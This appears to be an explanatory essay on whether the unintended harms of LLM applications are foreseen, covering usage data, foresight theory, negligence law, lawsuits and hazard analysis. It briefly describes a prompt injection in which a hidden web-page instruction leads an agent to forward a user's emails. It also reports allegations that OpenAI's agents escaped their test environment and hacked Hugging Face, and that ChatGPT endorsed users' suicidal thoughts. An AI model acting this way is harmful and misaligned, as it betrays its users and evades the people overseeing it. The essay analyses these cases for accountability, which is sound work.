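# Are the unintended harms of large language model applications being anticipated adequately?

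## The applications, their benefits and the meaning of unintended harm

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict which words are likely to follow a given passage. Companies have turned such models into chatbots, writing aids, programming tools and shopping advisers. ChatGPT, probably the most widely used, had more than 1 billion users by August 2026, according to *From asking to doing* (2026), a data release from its maker, OpenAI. These products sometimes harm their users, or other people affected by their use, in ways nobody intended. People disagree about how much of that harm the makers, researchers and regulators could have foreseen.

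### One model, many products

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM as a mathematical function. Its input is a string of tokens, which are word fragments, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. After "The kettle is on the", the token "stove" gets a high probability and "senator" almost none. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the function again, repeating these steps until it has produced a sentence or a thousand-line program.

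Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, which are billions of numerical settings, until the model predicts the next token well across the training text. At this point the model has few uses. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model answers requests well, for example by training it on ideal responses or by having a second model grade its attempts. They also add constraints to block harmful kinds of response. The ordinary software around the model, rather than either stage of training, gives it a particular job by determining what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out.

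In a copywriting tool, the user fills in a form with a product name, an audience and a tone. The software inserts these into a ready-made instruction for the model and displays the result as a draft. A code suggester, which runs inside a programmer's editor, sends the model the code around the cursor and displays a likely continuation in grey, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke or ignores. Each time the user writes to an assistant such as ChatGPT, the assistant sends the model the conversation so far and a set of standing instructions called the system prompt. If the developer adds a name, a personality and some memory of past chats, the assistant becomes a companion.

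An agent needs one more piece of software, which treats some of the model's output as commands. When the model produces an instruction to open a file or run a test, the software carries it out, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A recommender chooses or ranks items for a person. An LLM can do this when the software supplies a description of the person and a list of items to rank, such as jobs or songs.

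A person can check a draft or a suggested line of code before using it, but may check an agent's work only after the agent has acted. The distinction between these applications is less clear in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines usage records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used an outside tool, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT.

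The makers of a general model cannot list all its uses, because users can enter any text. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 for software development, for example, but by 2026 Johnston and colleagues found people using it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communications. OpenAI reported that the number of non-developers using Codex through individual accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. That growth started from a very low base, and fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the latest month of the study.

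ChatGPT users also broaden their use over time. Six months after signing up, they have tried twice as many distinct tasks as in their first four weeks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 43.5% of work messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A marketer who asks for help with an engineering problem is presumably less able than an engineer to notice a bad answer.

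### What people use them for

The newest large body of usage data comes from OpenAI, which has an LLM sort 1 million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic, with no person reading them. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, worked through the October 2026 release, the source of these shares:

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
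|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* that looking up information accounts for about another fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing. Many people first knew ChatGPT as a drafting aid, but consumers now use it mostly for advice on matters outside work.

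The older study by Chatterji and colleagues put the non-work share at 73% in June 2025, above the 67.8% in the new data for September 2026. OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months, as Rijo explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), so the two figures are not comparable and do not show that personal use has fallen.

The gaps in the data matter more for anyone looking for harm. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. It also covers only accounts with a declared age of 18 or over, so it includes children only if they gave a false age. Many people worry more about children's use of chatbots than about any other kind.

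Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. They contrast this with an estimate from online posts that ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. But consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is roughly 50 million messages a day.

Use varies by product. The Decoder reported that coding was still the top use of Claude, Anthropic's rival family of models, in February 2026, at 35%. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced, excluding those with its coding agent. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Among personal conversations, 22% produced recommendations, so assistants already do much of what recommender systems do,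 though they aren't called that.

Agents are still rare among individuals but much more common in organisations. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of users on organisational accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and that Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens those accounts got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

### What the tools are worth

The best-known measurement of the benefits for writing is Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time than the others, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

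*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, which combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Developers randomly given GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. Both studies tested tools from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are far more capable.

The evidence on agents is thinner. Johnston and colleagues cite a comparison of two products from the search company Perplexity on matched tasks, in which the more autonomous product did substantially more of the work and shortened completion times. Much of the other evidence concerns the size of the tasks people delegate. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.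 That figure relies on a model's estimate of the size of each request and does not measure the quality of the results. Johnston and colleagues also cite research in which large gains on single tasks only partly carried through to final output, because people later in the process remained the bottleneck.

Most of an assistant's value to consumers comes from use outside work. Chatterji and colleagues cite Collis and Brynjolfsson, who used choice experiments to estimate the consumer surplus from access to generative AI, meaning its value to users beyond what they pay. The estimate was at least $97 billion in the United States in 2024.

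The job site Indeed used an OpenAI model to write a short note beside each recommended job explaining why it suited the person. OpenAI reports that people started 20% more applications with the notes than without them, and that later success, in interviews and hires, rose by 13%.

These benefits are real, and a judgement that counted only harms would be one-sided. But the benefits are averages and totals, and a person whom a chatbot misleads about a medicine is not compensated when someone else writes a press release faster. A particular harm can be inexcusable even if the product that caused it is well worth having.

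### Unintended harm and misuse

An unintended harm is damage that neither the developer nor the user was trying to cause, such as when someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot got the number wrong. Misuse is the deliberate use of an application to cause harm or gain an unfair advantage. A scammer who has a chatbot write fraudulent letters is misusing it.

Coester, Adler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unintended Consequences of Large Language Models and Their Impact on Society* that unintended consequences can lead to "illegitimate harm" if providers fail to take them into account. They derive a duty on providers to do everything possible to avoid such harm from the principle "do no harm". Taken literally, this duty might keep a company from releasing anything at all. The useful part of the argument is that it bases a provider's responsibility on what the provider could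 have taken into account, whatever it intended.

A harm is harder to classify when a third party manipulates a product in a way its developer did not intend. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page on which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the user's emails. The model receives the user's request and the page as a single string of text, and may treat the stranger's instruction as part of its task. The stranger has misused the product, but for the user and the developer the leak is an unintended harm. Any assessment of the developer's foresight should include such cases, because the developer could have looked for the weakness that allowed the leak.

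An unintended harm can still be anticipated. A car maker does not intend road deaths but knows that there will be some, and a company can release a chatbot knowing that it will sometimes give dangerous advice. Judging foresight therefore means asking separately whether anyone named the harm, explained its mechanism, estimated its scale and acted on it before release, because people can do some of these things without doing the rest.

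### Why foresight fails

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of the problem in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), where he named five causes.

The first cause is ignorance. People act without the knowledge they would need to predict the result, sometimes because nobody has it and sometimes because getting it would take longer than they can wait. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could not have looked up what non-programmers would do with Codex.

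Merton thought that error very often came from habit, with people assuming that an action will work again because it worked before. A team that has always checked its chatbot by reading sample answers may check its new agent the same way and never look at the commands the agent runs.

Merton called the next cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", where somebody wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider other consequences. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, but the company wanted the better engine, and leaded petrol went on sale within two years.

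Basic values can have the same effect when people do what duty demands without regard to the consequences. Merton took the example from Max Weber's work on Protestantism. Believers worked hard and spent little because their religion required it. They grew rich, and their wealth gradually weakened the religion.

The last cause is the self-defeating prediction. A public forecast becomes part of the situation and changes what people do. Marx predicted that the mass of workers would sink further into misery, and Merton argued that this prediction helped to spread the labour organisations that slowed the process. The same effect makes old warnings about LLMs hard to assess, because the absence of a feared harm could mean that the warning was a false alarm or that it prompted somebody to prevent the harm.

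More research helps with ignorance and some kinds of error. It helps much less with immediate interest or basic values, which may leave people unwilling to use knowledge they already have.

Timing adds another difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet know its effects, and that by the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people were complaining about congestion and exhaust fumes instead, whole cities were organized around driving.

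LLM applications have less time between the two stages. By July 2025, less than three years after its launch, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. LLM makers do have one advantage over the road builders, since OpenAI can change a model's weights or system prompt after release, and sometimes does. But it can't control what has developed around the product in the same way, such as the code that other companies already run or the way people have come to work. By June 2026, 14 months after the first release of Codex, OpenAI's own staff got 99.8% of their output tokens from it rather than from ChatGPT.

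## What would count as adequate foresight

Nobody could predict everything that a billion people will do with a chatbot, so a fair standard has to require less than perfect prediction but more than a remark that things might go wrong. The four tests below were devised for this purpose, and no law or technical standard prescribes them. They apply to one harm at a time.

1. Did anyone name the harm before it happened?
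2. Did they explain its mechanism, meaning the steps by which the product would cause it?
3. Did they estimate how likely it was, or how many people it would affect?
4. Did anyone with the power to prevent or reduce it act on the forecast before release?

A researcher who writes that chatbots may give dangerous medical advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine, has named a harm. To explain it, the researcher would have to add that the model picks likely words, that a wrong number can be almost as likely as the right one, and that the user sees the same fluent sentence either way. The researcher could estimate how often the model gets doses wrong by asking it a thousand dosing questions and counting the errors. The company could then act by having its software fetch doses from a pharmacists' handbook.

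An academic or a journalist can name, explain and estimate a harm, but usually only the company or a regulator can act on the forecast. Companies also keep replacing the model behind a product, so a company that learns of a harm from one version and releases the next without a remedy has failed to act, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm the first time.

### Why naming a harm is too weak a test

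Naming a harm in advance can be of little use, as an invented example shows. Before launching a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a pharmacy chain asks two teams what might go wrong. One team writes ten specific forecasts, such as "gives a parent the adult dose for a child" and "confuses two drugs with similar names". The other team's three forecasts are "inaccurate information", "harm to vulnerable people" and "privacy problems". Over the next year the chain records eight different harms.

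Recall is the share of observed harms that a team had listed. Precision is the share of listed harms that occurred.

| Invented example | Ten specific forecasts | Three vague forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Precision | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

A list of anticipated harms can cover almost everything that goes wrong and still be too vague to help. If the team building a medicines chatbot lists inaccurate information, vulnerable people and private data, almost any problem will involve at least one of them. But a programmer who reads "inaccurate information" won't know what to change. If the team warns instead that the chatbot might give the adult dose for a child, the programmer can make it ask for the patient's age.

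Precision is also a doubtful measure because Merton's self-defeating predictions lower it. If the chain adds the age question and no child gets an adult dose, the forecast counts as a mistake. A careful team will also list some unlikely disasters, most of which won't happen. Recall and precision are still useful for comparing lists written at a similar level of detail, if someone also considers how serious the missed harms were.

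### Where forecasts break down

If nobody prevented a harm, there are three likely explanations. Nobody imagined it, somebody identified it but underestimated how common or severe it would be, or people knew about it and did too little because of the cost or because a competitor was about to release something similar.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) conjecture in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that a lack of imagination is often to blame when harms are not anticipated. They took the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too simple to capture the complexity of the future. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked researchers to describe how their work might cause harm, and Boyarskaya and colleagues examined the responses in 35 papers.

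Some researchers wrote that their work posed no "foreseeable risks" in defence, security and other sensitive fields, as if only war or mass disaster counted as harm. Others left the ethics to engineers who might later use the method. One team accepted that its method might fail in extreme circumstances but was sure that this would not harm society. Many overlooked people who neither build nor use a system, such as academics ranked by a website or musicians whose songs a streaming service recommends. Boyarskaya and colleagues also mention software that developers built to tell whether product reviews were favourable and that others later used to predict suicidal intent.

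The sample was small and included only papers that were online before a workshop deadline. A paragraph written to satisfy a conference rule is also weak evidence of what its author could imagine. Someone who writes "no foreseeable risks" may have thought hard and found none, or may have given the question little thought.

People can identify a danger and still underrate it. Everyone involved with the space shuttle knew that it could blow up, but their disagreement about how often mattered far more. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

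The lawsuits against OpenAI contain many allegations that the company knew of dangers and did not act. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the safety team under pressure from competitors and cut months of safety testing of GPT-4o to a single week. It also quotes a warning from the company's own safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Florida, which sued in June 2026, alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. These are one side's claims, and lawyers who need to prove fault have good reason to look for evidence that the company knew of the dangers rather than that it failed to foresee them.

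Asking a wider range of people what could go wrong helps when nobody has imagined a harm, and better measurement helps when people have underestimated one. Neither helps when a company ignores a risk because it is focused on the immediate result it wants, which Merton called immediate interest. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened without internal documents, because a company that misjudged a risk may release the same product as one that ignored it.

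### Hindsight bias

Anyone who checks old forecasts against later events knows how things turned out, and that knowledge affects their judgement. The classic demonstration is the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff had students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group.

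The students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%. Those who were told that the British had won, and judged from the same account how likely that had been, gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with other events and students, for a total of 24 comparisons. In every one, people thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It made no difference whether the reported outcome was true.

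In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, but this did little to reduce the hindsight effect, which still averaged 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered, and overestimated their foresight by 8.7 points. This last task is close to what a judge does when deciding what a company should have known.

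Reading about an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, and students who read of a Gurka victory gave it less. Readers of old papers about AI can make the same mistake. If a paper lists forty risks and one comes true, a reader five years later will notice that one and may forget the other thirty-nine.

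FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain. It still makes sense to rely on documents written before a harm occurred, and to read each one in full, including the warnings that did not come true.

### What the law expects

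Negligence law has long had a standard for what people should foresee. A person who owes others a duty of care must take reasonable precautions against harms that a reasonable person in the same position would foresee. A defendant who never thought of the danger can still be liable. The injured person usually does not have to show that the defendant could have predicted the exact sequence of events, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

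*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to write a duty of care into law. Until that happens, much depends on how courts apply existing law.

The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbour. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it skips a precaution for which B is less than P times L.

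Suppose that each year the invented pharmacy chatbot gives 5 million answers about doses, and 1 in 500,000 leads to a serious poisoning, or ten a year. If the average loss is $100,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year. An age question would prevent 60% of the poisonings, which is worth $600,000, and would cost $200,000 to build and run, so the company owes it to its customers to include one.

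Suppose that only 1 answer in 5 million leads to a poisoning. The age question would then prevent $60,000 of harm but still cost $200,000, so under Hand's formula the company could leave it out. The decision depends on how likely a poisoning is, and a company that has never estimated that likelihood cannot know whether the formula requires the question. For a new product, the estimate may be little better than a guess. The burden also includes what users lose, so a chatbot that refused every medical question would be safer in one respect but would leave many people without good advice.

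Judges seldom do this arithmetic, and hindsight can distort it when they or juries try. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought a flood likely enough to justify the cost. They told other people that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed, and more than half of this group judged the city negligent.

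The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, before release, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to evaluate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as any use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

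That covers much more than deliberate harm. A lonely teenager who confides in a homework helper is using it outside its intended purpose, and a provider could easily predict that. The weakness is the scope, because the high-risk category includes software that filters job applications but not normally a general chatbot or a code suggester. Providers of the most powerful general models have separate duties, which concern large-scale risks. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

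### Chatbots in court

A Canadian tribunal decided an early and much-cited case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket, but the airline had no such policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

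The chatbot was probably not an LLM, because the customer used it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the same principle applies to LLMs. A company that puts a chatbot on its website is responsible for what customers read there, even if it didn't foresee the particular mistake.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the US constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. She allowed most of the claims to continue, including product liability claims about the app's design, and accepted that Garcia had alleged enough to show that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. When ruling on whether a case can continue, a judge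 assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true.

The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December there were 33.

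Whether plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI should have foreseen a harm depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This is a strict liability claim, under which a maker may have to pay for a defective product even if it was careful. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families will depend more heavily on negligence claims, which require them to prove what the company should have foreseen.

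OpenAI also disputes foreseeability. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, it argued that any causes of the teenager's death included his own "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. In a Florida case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

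The argument about the gunman is stronger if OpenAI had to predict one man's crime than if it only had to predict that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would discuss violence with it, which anyone could have done. Courts will have to choose how broadly to describe the harm, much as the two teams at the pharmacy chain did.

Courts have so far mostly not addressed what counts as adequate foresight. In April 2026 a federal judge refused, in a procedural ruling, to pause another wrongful death suit while a related state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The danger in that case was easier to foresee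 because the alleged victim had already described it to the court, but the order was temporary and did not settle what OpenAI should have done earlier.

Eight state attorneys general took a different route when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states say that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and they cite whistleblowers to show that the company should have known better. OpenAI replies, in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". No system can be, but under Hand's formula OpenAI still had to take any further precaution whose burden was smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

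### California's case about agents

California's suit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026 applies foreseeability to AI agents. It concerns a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the fullest account of the state's reasoning. California says that OpenAI had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years, knew that its models were dangerous, and tested them without the safeguards it builds into its public products. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed obvious signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment. According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney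 general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation.

If those allegations are right, OpenAI had identified the harm and understood much about how it could happen, but did not do enough to prevent it. OpenAI responds that it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps came after the attack, so they have little bearing on whether it was foreseeable.

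OpenAI also objects to being singled out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint may be fair, but it makes it harder to argue that the problem came as a surprise. Common practice is also not a complete defence in negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

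### Does liability stop companies writing risks down?

If an engineer records a worry about a product, that record may later be used against the company in court. If companies respond by discouraging such records, the law will make foresight worse. This objection has some force, since California and the plaintiffs in the Lines suit both use warnings from OpenAI and its staff as evidence against the company.

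In an experiment reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people eligible for jury service descriptions of a car maker that had left out a safety improvement. They tended to propose heavier punitive damages if the company had first weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives at risk, which is roughly the calculation Hand's formula recommends.

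But having no written analysis of risks is a poor defence. Negligence depends on what a company should have known, so the lack of an analysis does not excuse it, and without one the company cannot show that a precaution was too expensive to be worth taking. Strict liability for a defective design may not require proof of knowledge at all. Withholding records can also create legal trouble. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted documents, and cites this as a reason for suing.

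Companies probably have the strongest incentive to stay silent about risks where knowledge raises the penalty, as it does with punitive damages. American medicine has a partial solution. Since 2005, a federal law has generally kept the error reports that hospitals send to approved safety organisations out of lawsuits, while leaving ordinary patient records available as evidence. Lawmakers could protect some AI safety reports in the same way. They could also require companies to evaluate the safety of products that children use and publish the results, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

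## Listing possible harms before release

To identify its risks, the invented pharmacy chain could start from a published list of harms, pick out those that apply and rate each one. It could then write up the results and ask a language model, or members of the public, what it had overlooked. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but have mostly checked whether the resulting lists looked sensible rather than whether the listed harms later occurred.

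### Starting from a published list

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm a technology might cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. Nearly all the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model works less well for some social groups |
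| Information hazards | 3 | It leaks private details from its training text |
| Misinformation | 3 | It gives bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Someone uses it for personalised fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | It seems human, so people trust it too much |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | It undermines creative work |

For each area they describe a mechanism. Misinformation, for example, arises because a model can give a high probability to a false sentence, and its training does little to teach it which sentences are true. They also label each risk "observed" if it had already appeared in practice, or "anticipated" if nobody had yet shown that it would. Anyone who later judges how well the list predicted harms needs these labels to exclude the harms that had already happened.

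The taxonomy lists many harms and their causes, but it does not estimate how many people each would affect. Knowing the cause of a risk can help developers decide where to intervene. If a model might reveal someone's address because it was in the training text, for example, the developer can remove such details before training. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Measures against toxic language, for instance, can make a model less useful to some social groups.

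Researchers compiled the taxonomy between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, and expected to miss risks that would emerge only later. They stated that they had excluded risks that depend on a specific application and risks that depend on abilities that models would not have for several years. Both exclusions are reasonable because they keep a general survey manageable. But OpenAI released its coding agent less than four years after the researchers finished, and a team that relied on the taxonomy would have found little in it about software that runs its own commands.

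The pharmacy chain would have a similar difficulty, because the nearest heading, "Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", covers its concerns but would not prompt the chain to ask for a child's age.

### Rating each hazard

Hazard analysis is a safety engineering method that lists what could go wrong, rates each item by severity and likelihood, and assigns measures to reduce the risk. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers adapted the method for Codex, a model that suggested code and powered GitHub Copilot. The 2025 coding agent of the same name is a different system.

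They began by testing what the model could do. Engineers already know roughly how a brake or a valve fails, but nobody knew this about a model that writes code. They then used the test results to list hazards from many sources, including how people might use the model, the design of the product, the law and the economy.

Each hazard gets a severity from 1 to 4. Category 1, catastrophic, includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, critical, includes injuries that put several people in hospital, and errors with serious consequences for many people. Category 3, major, covers an injury or a serious error that affects a few people, and category 4, minor, covers harm with no long-term effects. A letter for likelihood follows, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two together determine what the company should do:

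| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
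| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is "unacceptable", the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If it is "undesirable", upper management decides whether to accept it.

In one published example, a programmer is using Copilot to improve some software and enters code that contains a mistake, perhaps a subtle one. The model follows the pattern and adds more defects. The resulting software is insecure, which reduces its users' security and privacy. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B (critical and probable), which makes it unacceptable.

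They then assigned controls: tools that scan code for security flaws, extra training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these controls, they lowered the rating to 2C, meaning that the harm would be just as severe but would happen only occasionally, and management could choose to accept it. According to the last column of the example, people would check that the controls work by attacking the system to find its faults and by evaluating its output.

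To move the rating from B to C, the controls would have to make the harm roughly ten times rarer, based on example figures in the US military standard that Khlaaf and colleagues used for their likelihood scale. In that standard, an event is probable (B) if it has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of happening during the life of an item, and occasional (C) if the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Khlaaf and colleagues had no measurement showing that the controls achieved this reduction, and they acknowledge that the size of each control's effect "is still an open question". The 2C rating was therefore a target that OpenAI had not yet shown it had met.

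It is also hard to say what an "item" is when the product is a language model. The military can count its aircraft, and under its standard an event is improbable if it has less than a 1 in a million chance of happening during the life of one aircraft. But ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a harm that followed one message in a million would have happened 2,600 times a day.

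Another example shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. Khlaaf and colleagues considered the hazard that a state or political group uses Codex to build an aerospace or weapons system that kills people. They rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not write code "beyond tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". In their tests, the model struggled to keep track of four or more related variables and failed at programs in which several processes run at once, so it fell far short of what an aircraft would require.

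This rating depends entirely on the model's limits at the time. If a better model raises the likelihood of harm from improbable to remote, the rating becomes 1D and the risk undesirable. One more step up in likelihood makes the risk unacceptable, without any change to the product's purpose or users. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this and called for continuous evaluation of the model's abilities. By 2026 some people were giving the newer Codex agent more than a working day's work at a time.

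The controls in this example are less convincing. Khlaaf and colleagues lowered the rating to 3E by limiting how much code a user could request. The new rating reduces the severity from catastrophic to major but leaves the likelihood unchanged. A limit might slow somebody down, but it seems unlikely to make a finished weapon less deadly.

Still, the method requires more of a company than a taxonomy does: a sequence of events, an estimate of likelihood, a remedy and a way to check the remedy. It also specifies when management has to make a decision. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing among remedies by a principle from British safety law, that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle works much like Learned Hand's formula.

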